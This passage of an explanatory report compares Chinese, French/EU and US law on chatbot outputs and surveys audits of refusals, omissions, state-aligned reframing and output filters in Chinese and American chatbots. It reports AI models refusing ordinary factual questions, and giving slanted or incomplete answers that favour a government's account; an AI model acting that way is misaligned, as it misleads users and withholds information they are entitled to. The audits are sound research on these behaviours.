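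A law forbidding Americans to use Chinese chatbots because they repeat propaganda would conflict with *Lamont*, which protects adults' right to receive foreign propaganda. A law based on data security would have a better chance. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the US market, relying on the risk to Americans' data, not the content of the videos. That precedent applies more easily to DeepSeek's own website, which sends users' conversations to China, than to an open-weight model running on an American company's computers.

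## Four requests under the three sets of rules

Suppose three people, one each in Chengdu, Lyon and Columbus, Ohio, type the same four requests into a public chatbot. They ask for an account of what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989, an essay arguing that the Holocaust never took place, help with a lawful petition against a decision by their city government, and a sexualised image of a former classmate who hasn't agreed to it. The EU example is set in a specific member state because French law, not EU law, largely decides what happens with the essay.

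None of the three users has a clear legal right to an answer, so "appeal" below means a challenge to something the state has done, such as a fine or a conviction.

### The question about Tiananmen

In Chengdu, any ban would come from the Interim Measures' broad terms, such as harm to the national image. *Artificial Intelligence and Freedom of Expression in China* (Chen, 2025) describes another law that might apply, a 2018 statute against distorting or denying the deeds of officially recognised heroes and martyrs. Chen's examples of protected reputations include those of a dead firefighter and five soldiers from the Second World War. The government honoured soldiers who died in the 1989 crackdown as "Guardians of the Republic", so an answer that criticised them could plausibly break the same law.

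The provider is liable, and the state acts both before release, through filing, and afterwards. Chinese companies can in principle sue a government agency. But according to Chen, no Chinese court judgment has weighed the constitution's guarantee of free speech against a competing interest. A provider could dispute the facts or the procedure, but an argument that the answer was protected speech would fail.

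No law in Lyon or Columbus forbids an accurate answer or generally requires one, so DeepSeek may lawfully refuse the question there. A chatbot bought by a US federal agency is a partial exception, because refusing to answer a factual question could arguably break the contract's truth-seeking terms.

### The essay denying the Holocaust

An EU decision of 2008 requires member states to punish public denial of the Holocaust if it is likely to incite violence or hatred, and lets them narrow the offence further. France's Gayssot Act of 1990 goes beyond this minimum by punishing people who publicly dispute the Nazi crimes tried at Nuremberg, even if they incite nobody.

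The offence requires the denial to be public, so if the user in Lyon reads the essay alone, probably nobody has committed it. A user who posts the essay is liable, and the state acts only after publication. The law is unsettled on whether the chatbot's maker is also liable. The Paris investigation of Grok could help to settle this, although that case differs because Grok itself posted the Holocaust denial on X. A convicted user can appeal in the French courts and then complain to the European Court of Human Rights, but that court rejected a Holocaust denier's complaint in *Garaudy v. France* (2003) as an abuse of the rights he was relying on.

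China has no specific law against Holocaust denial, but the essay would probably fall under the bans on ethnic hatred and on false and harmful information. Enforcement may be weak. Chen finds that the authorities pursue hate speech less aggressively than political speech and tolerate some nationalist abuse.

The essay is legal in Columbus. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) that a statement doesn't lose First Amendment protection merely because it is false. If ChatGPT refuses to write the essay there, the reason is OpenAI's rules, not a legal ban.

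### The petition against the city

The First Amendment expressly protects the right to petition the government, which covers both the user in Columbus and the chatbot's maker. The French constitution lets local voters petition to have a matter put on their council's agenda. Neither country penalises a company for helping with a petition.

A petition can be lawful in Chengdu too. The Chinese constitution gives citizens the right to criticise officials, and the government runs offices that receive complaints. Several people may complain together, but they can send no more than five representatives in person.

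A useful answer would also explain how to gather supporters, which comes close to the "capacity for social mobilization" that triggers the filing requirement. An official might also say it undermines social stability. Chen describes "picking quarrels and provoking trouble" as a catch-all offence that prosecutors use against many kinds of expression. The law doesn't clearly forbid the chatbot's help, but the provider bears the risk if an official objects. Deflecting to official channels, as Kimi did, is the safe choice for the provider, but it leaves the user with no official decision to challenge.

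### The image made without consent

The EU's ban took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers selling, supplying and using a system that makes such images. Consent must be "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit" (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Providers need adequate technical safeguards before they put a system on the market (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*), but no official has to check them first. The AI Act's duties don't cover purely personal use, so French criminal law deals with the user in Lyon, who commits an offence by showing the image to anyone else.

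NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December, one day into the ban, that nine of the ten most popular "nudification" websites were still accessible in the EU. That is too soon to judge whether the ban works, but sites built for nudification are unlikely to add safeguards voluntarily.

In Columbus, the Take It Down Act probably doesn't apply if the classmate is an adult and the user keeps the image private, although state law might. The Act has no procedure for restoring a lawful image that a platform removes by mistake.

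China bans the image as obscene, and both the provider and anyone who distributes it can be liable. The ban applies even if the person depicted consents. Chen explains that enforcement aims to suppress all sexually explicit material, so a Chinese chatbot should also refuse an adult who asks for such an image of herself. The authorities also treat sexual satire of the state as pornography, so the ban has a political use that the European and American laws mostly lack.

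### The results together

| Request | Place | Does the law forbid the output? | Who is liable? | When does the state act? | Appeal against the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiananmen question | China | Probably, under broad bans | Provider | Before and after release | Court in principle, but no effective free-speech argument |
| | France | No | Nobody | It doesn't | Not needed |
| | US | No | Nobody | It doesn't | Not needed |
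| Holocaust denial essay | China | Probably, as ethnic hatred or false information | Provider | Before and after release | Court in principle, but no effective free-speech argument |
| | France | Yes, once public | Whoever publishes it; the chatbot maker's liability is unsettled | After publication | French courts, then the European Court of Human Rights |
| | US | No | Nobody | It doesn't | Not needed |
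| Lawful petition | China | Unclear | Provider, if officials object | Before and after release | Court in principle; nothing to challenge after a deflection |
| | France | No | Nobody | It doesn't | Not needed |
| | US | No | Nobody | It doesn't | Not needed |
| Sexualised image without consent | China | Yes, even with consent | Provider and distributors | Before and after release | Court in principle, but no effective free-speech argument |
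| | France | Yes | Provider and professional users under EU law; anyone who shares it under French law | Safeguards due before release, penalties after | EU or French courts |
| | US | Yes, once published | Publisher, and platforms that don't remove it | After publication | Courts; no procedure for restoring a wrongly removed image |

### What companies forbid without a law

In Columbus, a company can refuse all four requests without breaking any general law, so its own rules matter more to most American users than the statutes do. Those rules are often vague.

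Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025), in *That Violates My Policies*, compared the terms of eight developers with international human rights law. They asked, among other things, whether restrictions on hate speech and disinformation had a legitimate aim and were necessary and proportionate. Out of 16 points, xAI scored 11 and Anthropic 7. OpenAI, Google and the French company Mistral each scored 4, Meta and DeepSeek each scored 3, and Alibaba scored 2. Several of the companies let users appeal an account suspension, but the user in Columbus was denied an essay and still has an account, so such an appeal wouldn't help.

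The law can also influence a rule that looks voluntary. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama (2025), in *China’s AI Governance Ambitions and Their Implications for Free Expression*, give the example of Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, which had not yet taken effect when they wrote. It exempted informational chatbots from a duty of care if the company's use policy prohibited "discriminatory or harmful" content, but it didn't define "harmful". A company that banned Holocaust denial to qualify for the exemption would be following its own policy, but the state would have given it a reason to adopt it.

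### Where the rules meet and part

The three sets of rules are most similar in how they treat the image. All of them forbid publishing it, and China and the EU also act against the systems that produce it. A developer worried only about harm to the classmate would also train its model to refuse, so a researcher can infer almost nothing from a refusal about which government, if any, influenced the model. Nor can a researcher treat every restriction that a state requires as a departure from safety. By that test, the refusal in Lyon would have stopped being a safety measure on 2 December, when the requirement took effect, although neither the model nor the harm had changed.

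The Tiananmen question and the petition are more informative, because only China's rules give a company a legal reason to withhold an answer. If a chatbot refuses either request in Lyon or Columbus, no local ban can explain it. The refusal still wouldn't prove that China's rules were the cause, since American models in the Oversight Board's test also refused more often when asked to criticize governments that punish criticism.

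The essay separates France from the United States, but comparing the answers that users get in Lyon and Columbus could fail to reveal European influence. If a developer trained one model to satisfy French law and offered it everywhere, both users would get the same refusal, and the American user would probably attribute it to safety tuning.

### How comparative studies rank the three

In October 2025, The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, published the most direct comparison of AI speech laws, a report by Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues. It covers laws and policies on elections and political speech, hate speech, defamation, explicit content and copyright, along with measures that support expression, such as AI literacy programmes. On its scale, where a higher score means stronger protection of speech, the United States scored 93.8%, the EU 91.3%, Brazil 85.8%, South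 Korea 70.0%, India 58.5% and China 12.0%.

The United States ranked first mostly because of the First Amendment. The EU also has strong formal protections, but the report criticises its broad hate-speech rules and poorly defined "systemic risk" duties. China came last because its rules impose political control before a model produces anything. The four requests fit this order fairly well. The Tiananmen and petition requests have the same legal status in France and the United States, but a different one in China.

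The 2.5-point gap between the United States and the EU is much less reliable than the 79-point gap between the EU and China. Outside experts wrote the chapters on China, India, Brazil and South Korea, while the project's leaders drafted the American and European ones, and different authors may interpret the same criterion differently. The total scores also don't show why a jurisdiction lost points. Bans on fake videos of candidates and bans on fake nudes of classmates both restrict expression, but few people would think them equally bad for public debate.

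The choice of standard is also debatable. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues preferred human rights law to the First Amendment for judging companies, because the First Amendment protects speech that many other democracies outlaw. But the treaty they relied on most, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, also requires states to prohibit advocacy of hatred that amounts to incitement, and the United States ratified it with a reservation on that point. A ranking based on the whole treaty might not put the most permissive country first.

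Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama don't treat the order as settled. In December 2025, they warned that state laws on political deepfakes and the campaign against "woke AI" were undermining the American position. They also criticised European regulators who had objected to "biased" voting advice from chatbots and to content "offensive" to officials. The scores predate the EU's new ban, ChatGPT's designation and the American guidance on buying AI.

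Other objections apply to all such rankings. In *The politics of internet freedom rankings*, Lokot and Wijermars (2023) argue that such rankings help define the freedom they claim to measure, and that Western-leaning assumptions have dominated the definitions. They consider a league table badly suited to something with so many parts, and note that a high score can shield a state from justified criticism. A Chinese official could fairly object that the report gives no credit for social stability, but that would be a disagreement about values and wouldn't make Chinese law more permissive about Tiananmen.

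A second ranking also puts China at the bottom. *Freedom on the Net*, an annual study by the American organisation Freedom House, scores 72 countries on 21 indicators covering access, limits on content and violations of users' rights. TechRadar's *Global internet freedoms deteriorated (again) in 2025* (2025) reports that China and Myanmar came last in the 2025 edition, and that the United States and Germany lost ground. This supports the first ranking less than it appears to, because the study covers the internet in general, and Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net Research Methodology* draws on the same tradition of human rights law, so the two rankings share many assumptions.

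Neither country ranking predicts how a company will behave. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues also scored the eight developers and their models on a broader list of 27 questions, and Mistral's model got only 45.8%, although it comes from the EU. It lost many points because Mistral had made no explicit commitment to free speech and had disclosed almost nothing about training. But the model was among the most willing to answer controversial prompts.

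## Audits that put the same questions to many chatbots

Audits show what the chatbots actually say. Researchers can run them without the companies' cooperation, and others can repeat them later on newer models.

### 145 questions about Chinese politics

Pan and Xu drew 145 questions from three records of what China suppresses: events that censors removed from social media, events in Human Rights Watch's China reports from 2015 to 2022, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that China blocked individually before it blocked the whole edition in 2015. Many of the questions need only basic facts. A correct answer about Gao Yu, for example, has to identify her as a journalist and mention her arrest.

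Four of the nine models came from China (BaiChuan, ChatGLM, Baidu's Ernie Bot and DeepSeek) and five from the United States (three versions of OpenAI's GPT and two of Meta's Llama 2). A model can answer the same question differently each time, so Pan and Xu asked each model the full list of questions 100 times, in Chinese and in English. They tested Ernie Bot fewer times and only in Chinese.

They counted a reply as a refusal if it was short and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot". They also measured each reply's length and counted how many replies were completely inaccurate, meaning they missed the key parts of the correct answer.

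When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the American models refused more than 2.8% of the time, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o never refused. The Chinese models also tended to give shorter answers, even after Pan and Xu excluded refusals.

The Chinese and American models differed less consistently in their rates of inaccuracy. About 22% of DeepSeek's replies were completely inaccurate, but the rate for BaiChuan and ChatGLM was about 8%, within the American models' range of 6% to 10%. BaiChuan's low rate doesn't necessarily mean it answers candidly, because a model that refuses most questions has fewer chances to get one wrong.

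Some of the inaccurate replies disputed the question's premise. When Pan and Xu asked about Wei Jingsheng, a democracy activist, one Chinese model replied that no official information in China identified him as one. Others omitted the main point. When asked about internet censorship, a Chinese model reframed the question by saying that the government manages the internet in accordance with the law, and it didn't mention the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites.

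### Why Pan and Xu don't claim a cause

Chinese and American developers face different regulations, but they also use different training text, serve different customers and may have different amounts of money and computing power. Pan and Xu looked for signs that these other differences explained the gap.

The models refused more in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. This suggests that Chinese training text is not the whole explanation, because if it were, a Chinese model should refuse much more in Chinese than in English.

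Pan and Xu also separately analysed 30 of the 145 questions that they considered less sensitive. These avoid dissidents and repression, and cover subjects that the government allows people to discuss or on which it publicises its own view, such as top leaders. Pan and Xu checked their judgment by searching for each topic on Baidu, a censored Chinese search engine, and confirming that information was available. The Chinese models refused these questions much less often than the rest, and the gap with the American models shrank. If the models had refused questions only because they were weak or built for different customers, they should have refused both groups about equally often.

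This result is good evidence that the chatbots' failures don't come from general weakness. It is weaker evidence against an effect of training text, because censorship leaves gaps in Chinese text on the sensitive subjects. Those gaps seem more likely to produce wrong answers than refusals, so they would explain DeepSeek's inaccuracies better than BaiChuan's refusals.

The ChatGLM version that Pan and Xu tested came out before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023, and it refused far less often than the Chinese models released afterwards. American models showed little difference between the two periods. This pattern is consistent with regulation increasing refusals, but the comparison depends on a single early model. Pan and Xu mention ChatGLM's academic origins as another possible reason it refused less.

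Pan and Xu compared models that already differed in many ways, so they can't rule out that training text or engineering choices explain part of the gap. They call their results suggestive and say the results don't establish a causal link. A stronger design would compare several companies' models before and after the rules, but few Chinese chatbots existed beforehand.

The models date from 2023 to early 2025, and their developers have since replaced them. The 60% figure is for an early version of BaiChuan, so it is a poor guide to what a user in China would see in December 2026. The overall pattern may persist even if the figures change. *Controlling information in the age of AI*, by the press-freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF), describes the group's smaller test, in which three leading Chinese chatbots gave no information about Liu Xiaobo.

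### Political figures in six languages

Some models from outside China also avoid their home country's politics. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, by Noels and colleagues, examined how 14 models, mostly from 2024, answered requests about 2,371 political figures. Each request was "Tell me about" followed by a name, in whichever of the six official United Nations languages the model supported. About 3.3% of the 156,486 replies were refusals.

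Two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused most often when asked in Russian and about people born in Russia. DeepSeek and Qwen refused more questions about Chinese figures than about people from elsewhere. Google's Gemini, with its default safety filters on, most often refused questions about people from the United States and other developed countries.

Gemini's result suggests that avoiding politicians at home is not a reliable sign of state censorship. Gemini avoided American politicians even though no US law required it to, and Google had announced in 2024 that it would limit Gemini's answers about elections out of caution. Like any company, Yandex and DeepSeek have a commercial reason to avoid offending people in their main markets, in addition to whatever their governments require.

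Noels and colleagues also tried to identify the source of each refusal. They took error messages and canned texts that recur word for word as signs of a filter outside the model, and refusals that the model seems to have composed as signs of training. Only DeepSeek and Gemini returned errors, while GigaChat, YandexGPT and occasionally Baidu's chatbot returned canned texts. The inference is reasonable but not certain, because a model can learn a fixed sentence in post-training, as R1 seems to have done.

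The comparison of Gemini with and without its filters has a similar weakness, because the unfiltered version was an experimental Gemini model and the filtered version was Gemini 1.5 Pro. Part of the difference between them could therefore come from the models rather than the filters.

Some of the refusals weren't political. When the request named Michael Collins, Gemini replied that he could be an Irish revolutionary or an American astronaut, and the AI model that scored the answers counted this as a refusal. YandexGPT deflected a request about Hunter Biden, the son of former US president Joe Biden, by saying that many websites had information on the topic and linking to a search page.

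Noels and colleagues also looked for omissions. They counted one whenever a model left out a fact that at least 80% of the models mentioned, such as a crime a politician had committed. Baidu's chatbot rarely refused questions about Chinese figures, but by this measure it omitted a lot about them. The evidence is thin, though, because only 9 of the 57 Chinese-born figures had a fact that met the 80% threshold. The measure also doesn't adjust for answer length, and the models with the most omissions, including Anthropic's Claude, tended to write the shortest answers.

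### Following refusals over time

A single audit can't show whether a company later changed its policy. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that repeats the same test about every two weeks. It covers 421 social issues, 401 from the research topics of the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and 20 from research on Chinese censorship.

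One audit collected Wikipedia pages on each issue it covered, 3,121 in all, and asked each model to repeat the text. It tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 in English and DeepSeek in English and Chinese. It also ran the pages through OpenAI's moderation tool, a separate program that flags content such as violence or hate. Repeating an encyclopedia page is an odd task, and a model that declines might still discuss the subject. But the method gives every model the same content and makes most refusals easy to recognise.

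Between July and September 2025, overall refusal rates ranged from 1.2% for GPT-5 to 3.9% for GPT-4.1. DeepSeek's rate was in between, but it refused about 31% of the pages on subjects sensitive in China, compared with 4.9% for GPT-4.1 and 0.4% for GPT-5.

Over the same summer, Dai and colleagues noticed two unannounced changes in OpenAI's models. In the second half of August, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5's refusals of Israel-related pages did not increase. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing two pages, one on the history of abortion and one on abortion medication. GPT-4.1's refusals on abortion rose a few days later. Texas legislators passed a bill that week allowing private lawsuits against people who distribute abortion pills.

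The timing suggests a political explanation, but Dai and colleagues stress that they can only speculate. GPT-5's stated reason was that the pages contained dangerous procedural details or dosages, which is ordinary safety language. The samples are also small, with at most about ten pages per issue, so the jump on Israel amounts to roughly four pages.

Chance could also explain the change, because AI Watchman sends each page only once per round. To check, Dai and colleagues sent some pages to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. The model refused the page on the history of abortion every time and never refused a control page on skilled workers. It also refused a page on anti-abortion movements 75 times, having never refused it in the regular rounds, which shows that a single request can easily mislead. Dai and colleagues concluded that refusals on abortion probably did increase.

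DeepSeek barely changed over the same period. It was inconsistent on only 7 pages in English and 3 in Chinese, compared with 173 for GPT-4.1. Its one notable change came earlier in the year and concerned a text about Taiwan. In February 2025, DeepSeek refused to repeat the text in four languages but did so in Russian. In April it responded to the Taiwan page with its own text, calling Taiwan an "inalienable part of China". AI Watchman's refusal rate doesn't include replies like this one, so such a change would look like greater openness in its charts.

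### The US government's tests for state narratives

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has measured reframing more directly. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests whether models repeat Chinese Communist Party narratives that NIST considers inaccurate or misleading. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for such tests.

In September 2025, NIST reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many of these narratives as American models did. The American models were three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). The rates were still fairly low. DeepSeek V3.1 echoed the narratives in 5% of its answers in English and 12% in Chinese, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

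The center then tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI released in November 2025. On average, the model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when asked in Chinese and about 7% when asked in English, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*. In Spanish and Arabic it agreed with very few. Testing only in English could have made the model seem nearly free of state narratives. The Chinese score was close to that of an updated version of R1, the most censored Chinese model the center had tested. The center had added questions since September, so it warns against comparing these scores with the earlier ones.

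Several later evaluations give no such score, so they don't show whether newer models repeat the party's narratives more or less than the 2025 models did. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) covers capabilities and cost. NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also covers security and safeguards against misuse. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking.

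The method can detect a fluent but slanted answer that contains no refusal, which a count of phrases like "I cannot" would miss. Its weakness is that the tester is a government in open competition with China. The test checks for Chinese government narratives and has no matching list of misleading American ones, so a low score for GPT-5 doesn't show that GPT-5 is neutral in general. This one-sidedness doesn't make the Kimi result wrong, and the tester's bias can't easily explain the large difference between Kimi's Chinese and English scores.

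### From refusal to reframing

The most detailed evidence of a change between model generations comes from models that read images. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested nine open-weight models: seven Chinese models, Meta's Llama 3.2, and Pixtral, from the French company Mistral.

The researchers collected 200 pictures on subjects such as Xinjiang, Tibet and the 2019 Hong Kong protests, and asked the models, in Chinese and English, to describe them. In a separate test, they gave the models only the name of a person or event and asked for an introduction. These tests, together with others on altered images, produced 21,708 replies.

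Two AI models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, judged every reply. They recorded refusals separately from "state-aligned framing", which meant promoting the government's official account over the documented facts. For example, one reply described tanks on Beijing's Chang'an Avenue as a "military parade", and another called a detention facility a vocational training centre.

Four of the Chinese models are successive generations of Alibaba's Qwen:

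| Model | Refusals | State-aligned framing | Median length of answers, in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 9.0% | 4.8% | 203 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 5.4% | 7.2% | 328 |
| Qwen3-VL | 2.0% | 21.4% | 893 |
| Qwen3.5 | 4.6% | 33.0% | 806 |

Refusals roughly halved, though not steadily, while state-aligned framing rose almost sevenfold. Frank's scores for Qwen's text models are consistent with this. Yang and colleagues conclude that newer models have replaced a visible restriction with an invisible one.

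Framing rose by 28 percentage points, but it is too strong to say that it "replaced" refusal. Even if every request that Qwen2-VL refused had later received a slanted answer, that would explain only 9 of those points. Most of the increase must come from requests that Qwen2-VL, the oldest model, answered without a slant that the judges noticed.

Better image recognition might explain part of this. A model can't give the official account of an event it doesn't recognise, and older models may have described a famous photograph simply as people in a square. Yang and colleagues found that recognition matters. When they reduced a picture of the 1989 hunger strikers to a black silhouette, 9 of 54 replies still contained state-aligned framing, but silhouettes of a cat and a child produced none. Longer answers also leave more room for a slanted phrase, and one phrase could be enough for a judge to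 flag the reply.

Yang and colleagues call the trend descriptive because four models are too few for a proper test. Four results can fall in 24 orders, and only two of these are perfectly steady, one rising and one falling. Even a perfect trend would therefore arise by chance 2 times in 24 (about 8%), above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The models also differ in size, and the newest has a different architecture.

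The judges seem to have been cautious about flagging replies. Three human experts checked 200 replies. A majority of them agreed with 86% of Claude's framing flags, but Claude found only 44% of the replies that the majority had flagged for framing. The true rates may therefore be higher than those in the table. The experts also disagreed with each other fairly often about framing, which suggests that it is hard to distinguish an official account from an incomplete one.

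The study also repeated Pan and Xu's comparison of sensitive and less-sensitive subjects, with a similar result. State-aligned framing appeared in 18.4% of the Chinese models' replies on sensitive pictures and 5.9% of the others', compared with 3.5% and 0.4% on less-sensitive pictures. Overall, state-aligned framing was about 3.2 times as common in Chinese models as in the others with Claude as the judge, but only 1.6 times as common with GPT-5.5. With just two non-Chinese models, the difference was not statistically significant.

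Older audits probably missed many state-aligned answers. When Yang and colleagues tried a keyword method like Pan and Xu's on their own data, it detected 73% of the refusals but less than 5% of the state-aligned answers.

### Could limits on refusals explain the change?

China's limit on refusals gives developers a reason to reframe answers instead, which could explain the change in the Qwen series. None of these audits tested this hypothesis, and Yang and colleagues suggest only that changes in post-training may be involved.

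China's standards committee published the limit in February 2024, before Alibaba released any of the four models, so the rule can explain the change only if developers adapted to it slowly. Companies also choose which questions the limit applies to, so they could keep refusing one about the Xinjiang camps.

OpenAI has also moved away from refusals, without any such rule. In Dai and colleagues' audit, GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 and often offered a "neutral" summary or a version with passages removed. OpenAI has said it prefers this approach to a flat refusal. Users dislike refusals, which alone would give both Alibaba and OpenAI a reason to reduce them. It wouldn't explain why Qwen's new answers favour the Chinese government. That slant could come from the training text or from deliberate post-training.

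A better test would compare the change in refusals across subjects. If the limit caused the change, refusals should have fallen faster on subjects the Chinese standard requires models to discuss, such as history and ethnic groups, than on equally sensitive subjects outside its list. Researchers would need older and newer versions of several companies' models, and questions they had sorted before seeing any answers.

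### Few audits of European and American subjects

Pan and Xu, Yang and colleagues, and NIST all looked for restrictions on topics related to China. Noels and colleagues covered politicians from around the world. Only Dai and colleagues started mainly from American concerns, and none of the five started from European ones. Many other studies test whether ChatGPT leans left or right, but a model can lean left without refusing to discuss any topic. There seem to be few large audits of what chatbots refuse to say about European or American politics.

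Even Dai and colleagues' results on American subjects are hard to interpret. GPT-4.1 refused to repeat pages about US political figures more than any other category, with Joe Biden first, followed by Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. This may reflect political caution or the length of the pages, since politicians tend to have long Wikipedia pages and length was a stated reason in about 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals. Length isn't a full explanation, though, because GPT-4.1 refused a page on the persecution of Uyghurs as too long but repeated more than 380 longer ones.

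DeepSeek's refusal rate of 31% comes from a list of subjects that Chinese censors are known to target. Without an equally demanding French list, nobody can say whether that rate is high compared with, for example, a French model's refusals on French subjects. Such a list might include colonial massacres in Algeria, policing in the suburbs and the wearing of headscarves. The gap between DeepSeek and OpenAI on Chinese subjects would remain, but a French list would show whether Mistral's model also refuses questions on subjects that are sensitive in France.

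The omission isn't necessarily a sign of bias. Researchers can compile questions about China from records of the posts its censors delete and the pages they block, but they have no similar record of political taboos in democracies. Cost is also a factor. Dai and colleagues estimate that running their test every week on DeepSeek and the two GPT models would cost between $11,180 and $14,300 a year, and that repeating each request often enough to measure random variation could raise the cost a hundredfold.

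### Unknown causes and invisible omissions

A refusal can reveal little about its cause. In Dai and colleagues' test, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged subjects sensitive in China, including the one-child policy and peasant rebellions, more often than any other category. It usually gave violence as the reason, and it also flagged an account of the car crash that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter. The tool seems to react to descriptions of death and injury, which are common in accounts of repression, so the ranking does not by itself show Chinese influence. A safety filter can unintentionally hide some of the same history as a state censor.

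The tool flagged about 5% of the pages on Chinese subjects, while DeepSeek refused 31%, and an aversion to violence wouldn't explain DeepSeek's refusals on liberalism and freedom of speech. But most audits test a model through its developer's own service, so auditors can't always tell whether such a refusal comes from the model or from a filter. They also can't see the instructions that led the company to add it.

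Products built on a model may not give the same answers as the model itself. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that an open DeepSeek model answered that there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, but that a second model, trained on the first one's output, answered that the evidence showed "internment-type facilities".

Omissions are harder to interpret than refusals because nearly every answer leaves something out. Yang and colleagues listed the key facts that a faithful answer on each subject should contain. About 85% of all replies failed this test, and the two non-Chinese models failed slightly more often than the Chinese ones. Most of the failures were ordinary omissions, partly because the researchers usually asked only for a description of a picture. When a Chinese model describes a photograph of Tiananmen Square without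 mentioning the killings, it may have been trained to avoid them, or it may just be giving an incomplete description, as Llama also does.

Researchers can find omissions only if they know what an answer should include. Noels and colleagues compared each model's answers with those of the other models, which reveals what one model leaves out and the rest include, but not facts that most models omit. Yang and colleagues wrote their own lists of facts, so their results depend on what they thought to include. A user who asks about an unfamiliar event has neither the other models' answers nor a list of facts, so an answer can look complete even if it omits the most important fact.

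## Measurements of filters in live chatbot services

Researchers have two ways to tell a filter from a trained refusal. They can compare what the server sends to the browser with what appears on the screen. They can also put the same questions to one model on different hosts, because a developer's filters may be absent when another company hosts the model.

### Five Chinese services in March 2025

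Ablove and colleagues recorded the traffic of DeepSeek, Kimi, Qwen, ByteDance's Doubao and Baidu's chatbot. They developed 80 potentially sensitive questions with three experts on Chinese information controls. They wrote each question in English, Simplified Chinese (used in mainland China) and Traditional Chinese (used in Taiwan and Hong Kong), for a total of 240. Between 9 and 16 March 2025, they asked each chatbot every question five times, with web search available.

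A program typed each question into a new chat, so that earlier questions couldn't affect the answer, and saved what appeared on the screen. The researchers also recorded and decrypted the traffic between the server and their browser. Chatbots send an answer in small pieces as the model writes it, so the recording includes text that the service later removes.

In the Qwen exchange about who leads China, the server had already sent a correct answer when the service replaced it with a warning, so the block can't be a trained refusal. In the traffic, Qwen marks such blocks with an error for a failed data inspection at the output stage. The recording matters because someone who saw only the final screen could not have known that the model had answered.

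### Blocking at the question, search and answer stages

At the question stage, the service rejects a question before it searches the web or the model writes anything. DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen send an explicit error. Doubao and Baidu don't, so Ablove and colleagues inferred their blocks from pop-up messages suggesting a new topic and from missing answers.

Baidu's service sometimes blocked a request before sending any search results. Baidu, DeepSeek and Kimi also sometimes blocked requests after sending the results but before starting an answer. Kimi did this 121 times, nearly a third of its blocks. The services' search results included pages from Wikipedia and the *New York Times*, which people in mainland China can't normally open.

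DeepSeek gave an unblocked answer in only 22% of cases where it completed a search, compared with 88% where it skipped searching. The search results may have led the model to write something the filter caught. But DeepSeek searched only 15% of the time, and it may have done so mostly for questions that were already the most likely to be blocked.

At the answer stage, the service withdraws text after the model has started writing. DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen replace it with an error message. Doubao stops partway and adds a refusal that looks like part of a normal reply. Baidu's server sent the whole answer, but the page displayed only part of it, sometimes just a word or two. Blocked answers from DeepSeek and Qwen were on average nearly as long as their complete ones, so these filters often acted late.

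### From 186 blocked questions to 14

The services differed widely, although all five companies operate under the same Chinese rules:

| Service | English (of 80) | Simplified Chinese (of 80) | Traditional Chinese (of 80) | Blocked at least once (of 240) | Attempts blocked (of 1,200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 59 | 61 | 66 | 186 | 504 |
| Kimi | 37 | 39 | 41 | 117 | 384 |
| DeepSeek | 28 | 30 | 30 | 88 | 230 |
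| Qwen | 16 | 24 | 22 | 62 | About 223 |
| Doubao | 3 | 5 | 6 | 14 | At most 70 |

The last two figures in the right-hand column are calculated from other numbers that Ablove and colleagues report. They show that counting every question blocked at least once can mislead. By that count DeepSeek looks much stricter than Qwen, but the two blocked almost the same number of attempts. Qwen tended to block the same questions every time, while DeepSeek blocked more questions but each one less often.

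Doubao's low total doesn't mean that it answers candidly, because ByteDance may rely more on training, which these counts exclude. The traffic also wouldn't show a filter that runs entirely on the server and sends a substitute formatted as an ordinary answer. A lack of filtering technology probably doesn't explain the low total, since ByteDance sells it. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent all supply AI censorship tools to smaller companies. Two of these suppliers are at opposite ends of the table.

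At the question stage, Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao each blocked the same set of questions in both Chinese scripts but a largely different set in English. Qwen rejected two of the three questions about disputed sovereignty in English but usually answered them in full in Chinese. The filters seem more likely to use a separate list of terms for each language than to assess what a question means.

The filters also apply to users abroad. In February 2025, Ablove and colleagues ran tests from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan and found the same kinds of blocking. They didn't test from mainland China, where the services could be stricter.

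### Why the same answer is blocked only sometimes

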